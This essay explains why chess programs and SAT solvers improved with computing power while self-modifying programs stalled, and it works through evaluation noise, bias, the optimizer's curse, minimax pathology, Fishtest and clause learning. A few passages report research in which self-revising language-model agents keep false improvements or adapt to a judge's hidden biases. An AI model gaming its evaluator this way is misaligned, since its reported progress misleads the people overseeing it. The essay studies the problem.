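# Cheap, Reliable Evaluation and Why Some Search Methods Improved With Computing Power

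## What a search method needs from its evaluation

In artificial intelligence, search means solving a problem by proposing possible answers and testing them until one passes. It is one of the field's oldest methods. Chess programs search through sequences of moves. Satisfiability solvers try to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Theorem provers look for a chain of logical steps from axioms to a given statement. All three belong to symbolic AI, in which programs work on explicit structures such as rules, formulas and board positions rather than on the learned numerical weights of a neural network.

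These kinds of programs improved greatly as computers became faster, although theorem provers improved less steadily. Not everyone expected this. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) rated the chess programs of the day as competent amateurs. They also thought that two decades of experience had made brute-force search, which examines enormous numbers of positions, look much less promising for chess than it once had. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which was built around very fast search, beat the world chess champion.

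Some researchers built symbolic programs that changed their own rules or code and kept the changes that appeared useful. They hoped each improvement would help the program find the next one. The best known of these self-modifying programs is EURISKO, which rewrote its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. These programs did not keep getting better as hardware did.

There are two main explanations for why search methods improved with computing power while self-modifying programs stalled. The evaluation explanation is that search methods could test their candidates reliably and with little computation, while self-modifying programs had no such test for changes to themselves. The compute-scarcity explanation is that the computers of the time were too slow for self-modifying programs. If speed was the obstacle, an old self-modifying program should get much further on modern hardware, but if evaluation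 was the obstacle, it would mostly collect bad changes more quickly.

### Proposing and testing

A candidate is anything a search proposes and then tests, such as a move, an assignment of values to variables, a proof, a rule, or a change to a program. The evaluation is the test that determines whether the search keeps a candidate, or how the candidate ranks against others.

Newell and Simon wrote that to state a problem is to specify a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces possible ones. A problem can have a clear test but no good generator. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that produces only winning moves. A chess program therefore generates many moves and compares them using what Newell and Simon called "approximate, and often erroneous, measures" of whether a line of play leads towards a win.

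A good generator can reduce the number of bad candidates the test has to reject. To solve the equation AX + B = CX + D, a program could try one number after another in the equation. It could also subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C, which gives the answer directly. The hit rate, or the share of proposed candidates worth keeping, is close to zero for guessing and 100% for rearranging, though the test of a solution is the same for both.

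Most interesting problems allow no such shortcut. If each step offers B choices and a solution takes D steps, there are B^D sequences to consider. With ten choices per step, a computer that is a thousand times faster gets only three steps deeper in the same time. Speed alone helps little against this exponential growth, so much depends on what the search can learn from its tests along the way.

### Four properties of a test

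An evaluation is exact if its verdict is correct by definition. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is exact because the grid is correct if and only if every row, column and box contains each digit once. A judge's mark in a baking competition is not exact because it depends on the judge's opinion.

An evaluation is cheap if it takes little time and effort, like marking a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. At the other extreme, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that anyone can invent a new diet in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does people any good. Wei also points out that preparation can make a test easier to run. Somebody has to write the answer key, or the test cases for a programming exercise, but after that each check takes almost no time or effort.

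An informative evaluation tests unfinished work and predicts whether it will lead to success. Consider a combination lock with four ten-digit wheels. Trying a combination is an exact and quick test, but it is not informative, because the lock stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all four are. A thief may need all 10,000 tries. If the lock is worn and each wheel clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough. Newell and Simon made the general point that no search method can do better than chance if solutions are scattered at random, with no detectable pattern.

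Finally, an evaluation should be free of bias, which is systematic error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is biased. Noise is random error, as when a scale shows slightly different weights each time the same person steps on it. A test can have a lot of one and little of the other, and they require different remedies.

### What a budget buys

If a search has computing time T and each test takes time c, it can run T/c tests and will make about pT/c useful finds at a hit rate of p. When a test takes a millisecond, one day allows 86.4 million tests, and even a hit rate of one in a million yields about 86 finds. When a test takes an hour, one day allows 24 tests. Even if the hit rate is ten thousand times higher, at one in a hundred, the search makes only about one find every four days.

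Doubling the speed of the computer halves c and so doubles the number of finds, but only if the test consists of computation, which a diet trial does not. The hit rate must also stay the same, and it often falls once a search has made the easy gains. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured such a fall in experiments where language models rewrote their own instructions, starting from a single sentence. On one task, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites were improvements. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the version they would have replaced.

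The formula pT/c also assumes that one test settles the matter. When the evaluation is noisy, a single test says little about a small gain, and the search has to repeat it. The statistician Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of repetitions. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single trial and Δ the gain to detect. At 5% significance, a change with no effect will look like a real difference one time in twenty. At 80% power, a real gain of size Δ will show up four times in five. To meet both standards when comparing two versions, a researcher needs about

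n = 16σ²/Δ²

trials of each version. The derivation is short. With n trials of each version, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2σ²/n). An observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds about two standard errors. A true difference will clear that bar four times in five if it lies another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting Δ equal to 2.84 standard errors and solving for n gives roughly 16σ²/Δ². If the average of the old version is already known, only the new version contributes random error, and the requirement falls to 8σ²/Δ².

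For a result that is either a win or a loss, σ² is at most 0.25, which is its value when wins and losses are equally likely. The formulas then give these numbers of games:

| Gain in win rate | Games against a known baseline | Games per version when both are measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 400 |
| 5 points | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many trials. The same ratio appears in current work on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine benchmark runs per agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes 36.

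With these numbers, judging one candidate against a known baseline takes 8cσ²/Δ² of computing time instead of c. Since the test also misses one real gain in five, the expected number of useful finds drops to about pTΔ²/(10cσ²). If a game takes one second, a program looking for one-point gains needs more than five and a half hours per candidate and can judge about four candidates a day. With an exact test that also took one second, it could judge 86,400 a day.

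Noisy evaluation is a bigger problem when few of the changes tested are real improvements. Suppose that a program tests 1,000 changes to itself, of which ten are real improvements and 990 make no difference. At 80% power, it will find eight of the ten. At a 5% significance level, half of the false alarms will look like improvements, so about 25 of the useless changes will also pass, whereas an exact evaluation would reject them all. About three quarters of the changes the program keeps will then be useless. A 1% significance level would cut the number of useless changes that pass to about five, but the 16 in the formula would rise to 23.5, according to Lehr's table, so each test would need about 47% more samples.

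Faster computers can relieve the shortage described so far. When a program needs 20,000 trials to judge one change, lacking a fast test and lacking computing power are the same problem. They become different problems when the test has errors that more trials do not remove.

### Bias and the inflated best score

The average of n noisy scores equals the true value, plus the bias, plus a random error of about σ/√n. A hundred repetitions cut the random error to a tenth but don't change the bias, so someone who steps on the faulty scale a hundred times will get a precise weight that is two kilograms too high.

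A bias that is the same for every candidate does little harm to a search, because it cancels out in comparisons. A scale that adds the same amount to every reading still shows correctly who has lost weight. A bias that favours some candidates, such as a teacher's preference for long essays, is more harmful. A search that keeps the highest scores will then tend to keep candidates that the test overrates. A larger search has more chances to find them, so a faster computer can make the result worse. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this danger for agents scored by a judge, which may adapt to the judge's hidden biases rather than to the real objective.

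Selection also produces a systematic error, even when every score is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate. In their simplest example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because the option with the highest estimate is the one with the most favorable error.

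The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang give averages of 1.03 standard deviations for the best of four and 1.77 for the best of sixteen. For a large number of candidates K, the average approaches √(2 ln K), so the best of a million worthless candidates would score about five standard deviations too high. The top scorer may still be the best available choice, but taking its score at face value can lead the search to replace an existing version that is better.

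Hu and Tang tested how the number of evaluation questions affects the reliability of a search's scores. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a small set of questions. They also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. When the program used 16 questions for selection, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

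In a more worrying case of their mathematical model, all proposed changes are equally harmful and the program draws new test questions each round. Some changes still score well by luck, and the program adopts them. Each adoption is recorded as a gain, but real performance declines. Extra computing power makes such adoptions more frequent if it is used to propose more candidates per round, and rarer if it is used to run more test questions.

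It is less clear how often real systems decline in this way. *PACE* (2026) studied language-model agents that revise themselves. A keep-if-better rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and a check with the model's random variation switched off classed 72 to 100% of them as false improvements. Rules with a statistical threshold accepted fewer than one change per run. Under the keep-if-better rule, the weakest agent lost about five points of accuracy, but the strongest had no net loss. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but could not reproduce it in their preregistered study. The stricter acceptance rules they tried did not improve final results either. There is good evidence that noise inflates reported progress and fills a program with pointless changes, but weaker evidence that it makes the program worse.

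Reusing the same test questions is also a problem, because each decision to keep or reject a change reveals something about those questions, and later candidates can come to fit them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) treats this as a multiple-comparisons problem, in which the statistical threshold has to account for every sequence of decisions the program might have made.

### Verification as a principle

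Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of programs through reward), proposed the "verification principle" in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). It states that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. If it can't verify its knowledge, people have to find the errors, and the system can't grow beyond what people can monitor.

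Sutton named game players, planners and genetic algorithms (programs that breed and select candidate solutions) as systems that already verify their own choices. A chess program can support its choice of move with the tree of continuations it has searched. He contrasted this with early chess programs, for which programmers wrote rules about what kind of move to make in each kind of position. The rules multiplied and interfered with one another, and these programs lost out to the brute-force searchers.

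Sutton also saw that a program may check itself at one level and not at another. Deep Blue could not search to the end of the game, so it scored positions with a function that people had tuned and the program did not check. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, did assess and improve its own scoring function. Like Deep Blue, planning programs relied on something they did not check, in their case descriptions of what each action does. Such descriptions are easy to get right in chess, where the rules fix the result of every move, but much harder to get right for an errand across an office building.

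In a companion note, Sutton (2001) explained that verification is so often missing because it takes much more work to spell out the sights and touches that would confirm there is a book on the table than to enter the statement that there is one. He also distinguished a procedure from its verifier. A robot may have a routine that labels objects as chairs but no way to notice when a label is wrong. If it can try to sit on the object and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct its own labels.

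Both texts offer arguments rather than experiments, and they criticize rules and facts that people entered by hand. Sutton did not discuss programs that rewrite their own rules, so applying his principle to them, as the evaluation explanation does, requires separate evidence.

Wei's essay puts a similar idea in terms of training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

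- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check corresponds closely to the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions by quality, and does more than pass or fail them.

The list only partly matches the four properties above. Speed and parallel checking both make evaluation cheap. The fourth condition, which Wei calls low noise, covers both noise and bias, although repeating a test reduces only the noise. The fifth concerns ranking finished solutions, which a test can do well without giving any guidance about half-finished ones.

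Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. He notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because there are few such benchmarks to compare with the solved ones. Wei also limits his strongest claim to tasks that are possible to solve. This makes the law difficult to refute, because a task that is easy to verify but remains unsolved might be impossible.

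The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes Sutton telling an MIT audience that an intelligent agent must be able to tell for itself that it is doing well. He combined this with the thesis of his essay "The Bitter Lesson", that methods which scale with computing power, through search and learning, eventually overtake methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* (The Decoder, June 2026) reports his account of discovery as a process of variation, evaluation and selective retention. He argued that programs that only generate text or images supply the variation, but if nothing recognises the value of a new idea, "it flickers away and is lost".

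According to The Decoder, the evaluation can come from people or from a well-defined goal: checkmating the opponent, finding a proof that passes a formal check, getting a program to run, or earning a high reward in a simulation. Checkmate and a valid proof are exact, but they come only at the end of a search, so the search needs another way to choose among unfinished lines. A successful run shows that a program worked on the inputs it received, but not that it is better than the one it replaced.

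## Chess: exact results and approximate scores

Checkmate is an exact test, but in the middle of a game it is usually dozens of moves away, so a chess program must rely mostly on estimates of unfinished positions. Many of these estimates are wrong, but more computing power still made chess programs much stronger.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

Minimax is the standard procedure for choosing a move by looking ahead. Suppose that White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and that Black has three replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions, and higher numbers are better for White:

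| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| B | 2, 8, 9 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 7 | 1 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest score that can follow it. White should play A, which is worth 3. Move B could lead to a 9, but Black would choose a reply with a lower score. A deeper search works backwards from the last positions, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves.

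Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with five scores instead of nine. Examining A shows that White can get at least 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B is worth at most 2, and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C rules out C in the same way. This saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had examined C, then B, then A, and had always left Black's best reply until last, it would have needed all nine scores.

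A full search to a depth of d plies (moves by one player), with b moves per position, must score b^d positions. With perfect move ordering and an even depth, alpha-beta scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1. To show that White's best move is worth at least 3, the program must consider every reply by Black but only one good move for White at each turn. To show that White has nothing better, it must consider every move by White but only one good reply by Black. In both cases the tree branches only at every second ply, which halves the exponent.

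A typical chess position has about 35 moves. A full search to eight plies would score about 2.25 trillion positions, while alpha-beta at its best would score about three million. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* notes that the method usually performs reasonably close to its best case. Programs can approximate the ideal move order by sorting moves with the scoring function before searching them. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35.

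Alpha-beta pruning adds no errors of its own, because it always returns the minimax value. The accuracy of that value depends on the scores at the ends of the tree. The choice of A in the example would be provably correct if all nine positions were finished games, but if they are unfinished, their scores are estimates, and errors in them could make A the wrong choice.

### What an extra ply is worth

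In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson measured how much a chess program gains from searching deeper. He had Belle, the reigning world computer chess champion, play against versions of itself that differed only in search depth.

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes both of Thompson's experiments. In 1982 Thompson tested depths of three to eight plies in 20-game matches between versions one ply apart. Each extra ply added an average of 246 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 246 points therefore corresponds to a score of about 80%. In 1983 Thompson and Joe Condon played every version from four to nine plies against every other, 300 games in all. The average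 gain was 217 points per ply, with a slight hint of smaller gains from six plies onwards.

Matches of 20 games are too short to settle the question. By Heinz's formula, a score of 16 out of 20 has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. The deeper version's real advantage could be less than 100 Elo points or more than 500. Heinz estimated that researchers would need at least 1,000 games per match to detect diminishing returns, and he ran such an experiment with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program:

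| Depths compared (plies) | Games | Score of the deeper version | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 and 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell by half between seven and twelve plies. Heinz had 95% confidence that the gains were smaller at higher depths than at lower ones, although he could not say precisely how fast they shrank. The deeper version lost about 11% of its games at most depths, but it won less often as draws rose from 30.5% of games in the shallowest match to 52.4% in the deepest. The result applies to one program playing against itself, and rating gains against other opponents may differ.

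Each extra ply takes about six times as much work, so a steady gain per ply requires computing power to grow exponentially. Computers did become faster at a roughly exponential rate. Heinz also lists an experiment with Zugzwang, a chess program that ran on many processors. Over nine successive doublings of search speed, it gained an average of 109 points per doubling, though with only 50 games per match.

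The 1997 version of Deep Blue had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined more than 100 million positions per second on average. Its predecessor Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, examined about 700,000. Deep Blue's scoring function combined about 8,000 features of a position, such as the placement of the pieces, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns. The chips calculated the most important features almost instantly and took longer over the rest only when a rough score was not good enough. People had tuned the scoring function largely by hand, and its scores were fast to compute and informative, but not exact.

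### When deeper search makes play worse

Programmers had good practical evidence that deeper search improves play, but no theory to explain why. Nau (1979) tried to supply one in *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees* and found a large class of games in which deeper search makes decisions worse unless it reaches the end of the game. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Don Beal independently discovered the same effect, which researchers call minimax pathology.

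A small calculation shows how searching deeper can lead to worse moves. In the simplest game in Nau's class, every position offers two moves. If the player to move can win, one move wins and the other loses; otherwise, both lose. Suppose a scoring function labels each position a win or a loss and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for every position. A program choosing between a winning and a losing move scores the two resulting positions and flips a coin if the scores are equal. It chooses correctly 90% of the time. If it searches two plies beyond those positions and applies minimax, it chooses correctly 83% of the time. This falls to 73% at four plies and 64% at six.

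These errors grow because minimax selects extreme scores, as in the optimizer's curse. If both moves in a position lose, a single wrong score makes the position look won. The chance that at least one of the two scores is wrong is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, nearly double the original error rate of 10%. If only one move wins, the error rate after one ply falls to 9%, which is too small a drop to offset that increase.

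Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, states the general result. Let every position in which the choice matters have m correct moves and n wrong ones. For almost every pattern of scoring errors, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the probability of a correct decision approaches

m/(m + n)

as the search gets deeper. A player who picked moves at random would do equally well. At great depth, all the moves tend to receive the same score, so the program has nothing to choose between. Nau's computer experiments showed a related pattern that he called "manic-depressive": all moves looked good at one depth and bad at the next.

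The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the tree has the same structure everywhere and that scoring errors are independent of one another and equally likely at every depth. Nau also excluded draws, mainly to simplify the mathematics.

Nau himself pointed out that Belle and other strong chess programs did not seem to have the problem, and suggested three reasons. A scoring function that makes fine distinctions causes pathology only when positions have very many moves or few good ones. Real positions also differ in how secure they are, and a good scoring function leads the player towards positions with many winning moves, where mistakes are less likely. Finally, the deeper search reaches the end of the game first, and the program can play perfectly from then on, which may make up for earlier losses. Nau still suspected that pathology could occur for a few moves at a time in level positions,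 though he called this highly speculative.

Many later researchers focused on the assumption of independent errors. Two chess positions one move apart have almost the same pieces on almost the same squares, so a scoring function will tend to misjudge both in the same way. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, confirmed that such similarity prevents pathology, but also found that chess programs may avoid pathology without it. In his model, the value of a position is a real number instead of a win or a loss, and each move changes it by a limited amount. A few moves from a level position, most positions are still nearly level, and a modest error can make the wrong side look better. Further down the tree, many positions are clearly won or lost, and an error of the same size rarely changes which side looks better. This was enough to offset the growth of errors under minimax. Pathology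 returned when Luštrek allowed only a few distinct scores, and it was more likely when positions had many moves.

Another explanation is that chess games can end early. In Nau's trees, every finished position lies at the same depth, too deep for the search to reach, but a chess search often finds checkmates before its depth limit. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites analysis showing that the effect disappears if each position has a high enough chance of ending the game, so a few exact results can make up for many unreliable estimates.

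In an experiment published in 1994, Beal and Martin Smith replaced a chess program's scoring function with random numbers. Deeper search still led to better play, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. This is probably because the highest of many random numbers tends to exceed the highest of a few. Minimax therefore favours positions in which the player has many moves and the opponent has few, which is an advantage in chess.

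Chess programs improved because their scores were quick to compute and had errors that a deeper search could reduce, not because their tests were exact. Nau's trees show that a deeper search does not reduce the errors of every approximate score.

### Programs that changed their own scoring

A program can also try to improve its scoring function. Each candidate is then a change to the program itself, judged by whether it makes the program play better.

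Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that adjusted its own scoring. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reports that the program learned to play better than he did in eight to ten hours of machine time. Samuel gave it the rules, a general sense of direction and a list of features that might matter, but did not specify how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it was good or bad for the player.

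The program learned partly by playing against a copy of itself whose scoring stayed fixed. During play, it compared its score for the current position with the score it obtained by looking ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer together. Looking ahead usually gives a better estimate, so this could correct the scoring with little computation. But the search used the same scoring function, so the two scores could agree and both be wrong. In long runs of self-play, the program sometimes got worse, and Samuel had to reset its largest weight to zero. His follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a much stronger program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

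TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Sutton praised for improving its own scoring, tied its estimates to the results of games. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that deep search is impractical in backgammon because there are 21 possible dice rolls, with about 20 legal moves for each, so every ply multiplies the number of positions by several hundred. A strong program therefore has to evaluate positions well, and TD-Gammon used a neural network to do this.

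The network played both sides of each game and always chose the move with the best estimated outcome. After each move, it changed its weights w by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), with the sum running from k = 1 to t.

Y(t) is the network's estimate of the result at move t, so the difference in square brackets is how much the estimate changed in one move. If the position turned out better than expected, the earlier estimates were probably too low. The gradient ∇Y(k) measures how each weight affected the estimate at move k. The constant α sets the size of the correction, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of it reaches earlier moves. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Every series of corrections therefore ends with an exact result, which Samuel's comparison of estimates did not provide.

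The network started with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a version with no built-in knowledge of strategy played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on experts' games. When he added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, TD-Gammon became much stronger than any previous program. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading human players in 1991. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. These matches were too short to rank closely matched players, but Robertie's analysis of the program's play also placed it close to the best humans.

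TD-Gammon learned its weights without playing matches to test individual changes. After every move, the formula gives a direction in which to adjust each weight, and mistakes in single steps tend to average out over many games. This avoids most of the work of judging changes one at a time, but it applies only to numbers that a program can adjust in small steps. A programmer who rewrites part of a search procedure has no gradient to follow and has to compare the old and new versions by playing them against each other.

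### The price of a 2-Elo improvement

The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, make such comparisons with a system called Fishtest. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, a developer submits a code change, and volunteers' computers download the current and modified versions and play them against each other. Many proposed changes would add only a few Elo points, or none.

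Consider a change that adds 2 Elo. Its expected score against the old version is

1/(1 + 10^(−2/400)) ≈ 0.503,

or about 0.29 percentage points above an even result. Since a program must score 50% on average against an identical copy, the baseline is known, and the formula 8σ²/Δ² from the previous section applies. If there were no draws, the test would take about 240,000 games. If half the games are draws, the variance falls by half and the test takes about 120,000.

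Choosing a move takes much less computation than judging a change to the program. Games in Heinz's experiment lasted about 66 moves per side, so judging this one change over 120,000 games means choosing about 16 million moves. If each choice involves scoring 100,000 positions, the test requires more than a trillion scores. A single processor that finished a game every 30 seconds would need about six weeks.

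Fishtest saves computing time by deciding during the test whether to continue. The usual method is a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, for example that the change adds 2 Elo and that it adds nothing. As results arrive, the system calculates their likelihood under each hypothesis and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods. With error rates of 5%, it accepts the change when this number rises above ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and rejects it when it falls below −2.94. A clearly bad change fails early, while a borderline one may need a very long test. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, the system uses a generalised version of this test, which estimates unknown quantities from the games themselves.

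It also analyses games in pairs, which have five possible combined results, from two losses to two wins. The two versions swap colours between the two games, so an opening that favours White helps each version once. This removes much of the variation from openings, so the test needs many fewer games. Another statistical check flags volunteers' computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

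The Stockfish 15 release notes show how much computing this takes in practice. The developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Over the preceding year, volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games. If the two figures cover about the same period, the developers used an average of some 77,000 games per change tested and about five million per change kept. Even at 30 seconds per game, a billion games would occupy one processor for more than 900 years.

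If the other 12,800 changes had no effect and each had a 5% chance of passing, about 640 would pass a single test. Fishtest normally requires a change to pass one test in fast games and another in slower games, as Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains for new neural networks. If the two tests were independent, only about 32 would pass both. Many rejected changes are probably harmful, so the real number should be lower.

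Stockfish's developers can tune numerical settings with a method closer to TD-Gammon's. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation changes all the chosen parameters at once by small random amounts, tests those changes against the opposite changes in games, and shifts the parameters towards whichever did better. The number of comparisons per step does not grow with the number of parameters. The method only tunes existing settings, so new search techniques still have to come from the developers.

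Faster computers or more volunteers reduce the noise in Fishtest's results, but not the bias. A change might help only against earlier versions of Stockfish or only in fast games, and playing more of the same games would not reveal this. Tournaments against other programs provide an outside check, and they supported Fishtest's results. When version 15 came out, Stockfish had won 16 game pairs and lost none in the Top Chess Engine Championship final then under way.

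## Satisfiability solvers: answers that can be checked at once

A satisfiability solver can often prove that an unfinished answer is wrong, whereas a chess program relies mostly on estimates. The solver can then use the reason for the failure to avoid similar mistakes.

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Engineers translate many practical questions into this form, such as whether a chip design can ever reach a faulty state. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving every formula would also yield fast methods for a huge range of other hard problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

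### A small formula

Suppose that a host is choosing among five possible guests: Anna, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eve. The variable a is true if Anna comes, b is true if Ben comes, and so on. The host has five conditions:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬c ∨ d | If Carla comes, Dan comes |
| ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e | If Anna and Dan both come, Eve comes |
| ¬d ∨ ¬e | Dan and Eve do not both come |
| b ∨ c | Ben or Carla comes, or both |
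| ¬b ∨ c ∨ e | If Ben comes, Carla or Eve comes |

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Each condition is a clause, a list of literals, which are variables or negated variables. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true, and the formula is true if all its clauses are.

To check a guest list, a program looks up the value of each literal and confirms that every clause has at least one true literal. This formula has 12 literals, so the check takes at most 12 steps. The time for a check is linear in the length of the formula, so a formula with ten times as many literals takes at most ten times as long.

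Finding a good assignment is much harder. Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, and each additional variable doubles that number. With 100 variables, a program that tested a billion assignments per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

### Learning from a conflict

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which researchers developed in the 1990s. The solver builds up an assignment one variable at a time. On the guest list, it could proceed as follows:

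1. **Decide.** Nothing is certain yet, so the solver guesses that Anna comes. It then guesses that Ben comes and that Carla comes.
2. **Propagate.** If all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one must be true. Since Carla comes, Dan must come. Since Anna and Dan come, Eve must come.
3. **Meet a conflict.** Dan and Eve are now both on the list, which breaks one of the conditions.
4. **Learn a clause.** The solver looks for the cause. It added Eve because of the clause ¬a ∨ ¬d ∨ e, and this led to the conflict with ¬d ∨ ¬e. The variable e can make only one of these clauses true, so another literal has to make the other one true. It follows that ¬a ∨ ¬d must hold: Anna and Dan cannot both come. The solver adds this clause to the formula.
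5. **Jump back.** The new clause does not mention Ben or Carla, so the solver drops both guesses and keeps only Anna. The new clause now rules out Dan. Without Dan, Carla cannot come, so Ben must come, and therefore Eve must come too. Anna, Ben and Eve satisfy all five conditions.

Older solvers just returned to the most recent guess and tried the opposite. If such a solver later tried leaving Ben out, it would have to invite Carla and run into the same conflict again. *Conflict-driven clause learning SAT solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2009) explains that the learned clause prevents this repetition.

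A learned clause can also rule out more than the attempt that failed. Four of the 32 possible guest lists include Anna, Ben and Carla, but eight include both Anna and Dan. A clause with k literals excludes one in every 2^k assignments. In a formula with 1,000 variables, a learned clause with ten literals excludes about a thousandth of all assignments, far more than any computer could test one by one.

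A conflict gives exact feedback on an unfinished candidate, because once a partial assignment makes a clause false, no choice of the remaining variables can repair it. A search that relies on conflicts therefore does not accumulate errors as it goes deeper, unlike the game-tree searches that Nau studied. But a partial assignment with no conflict may still be impossible to complete, and propagation may not reveal this until much later. The solver also has to guess which variable to try next, though a poor guess only slows the search and cannot lead to a wrong answer. Chaff, an influential solver from 2001, used a rule of thumb that favours variables from recent conflicts.

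*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) provides evidence of how much this feedback matters. The tests included several solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special programming tricks. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. Knuth's plain backtracking solver solved six formulas on a computer from 1999 and four on one from 2019. His clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. The backtracking solver also benefited from the faster machine when a preprocessor simplified the formulas first, solving four on the old computer and 45 on the new one.

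### An exact score can be a poor guide

Local search instead starts with a complete assignment, counts the false clauses, and flips one variable at a time to bring the count down to zero. The count is exact and quick to update, because a flip affects only the clauses that contain that variable. But it may be a poor measure of how far away a solution is.

One example is a formula with 100 variables, x₁ to x₁₀₀. One clause requires x₁ to be true. The other 99 clauses require x₂ to be true if x₁ is, x₃ to be true if x₂ is, and so on up to x₁₀₀. The only solution is to make all 100 variables true.

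| Assignment | False clauses | Variables with the wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 1 | 100 |
| True, false, true, false, and so on | 50 | 50 |
| All true except x₁₀₀ | 1 | 1 |
| All true | 0 | 0 |

The assignment with every variable wrong gets the same score as the one with a single error, and a much better score than the one that is half right. If a local search starts with all variables false, flipping x₁ fixes one clause and breaks the next, so the number of unsatisfied clauses stays at one. The search can then make progress by flipping x₂ or undo its progress by flipping x₁ back, and the count is one either way. A program that chooses at random at each step needs 100² = 10,000 flips on average. A clause-learning solver needs no guesses, because x₁ forces x₂, x₂ forces x₃, and so on down the chain.

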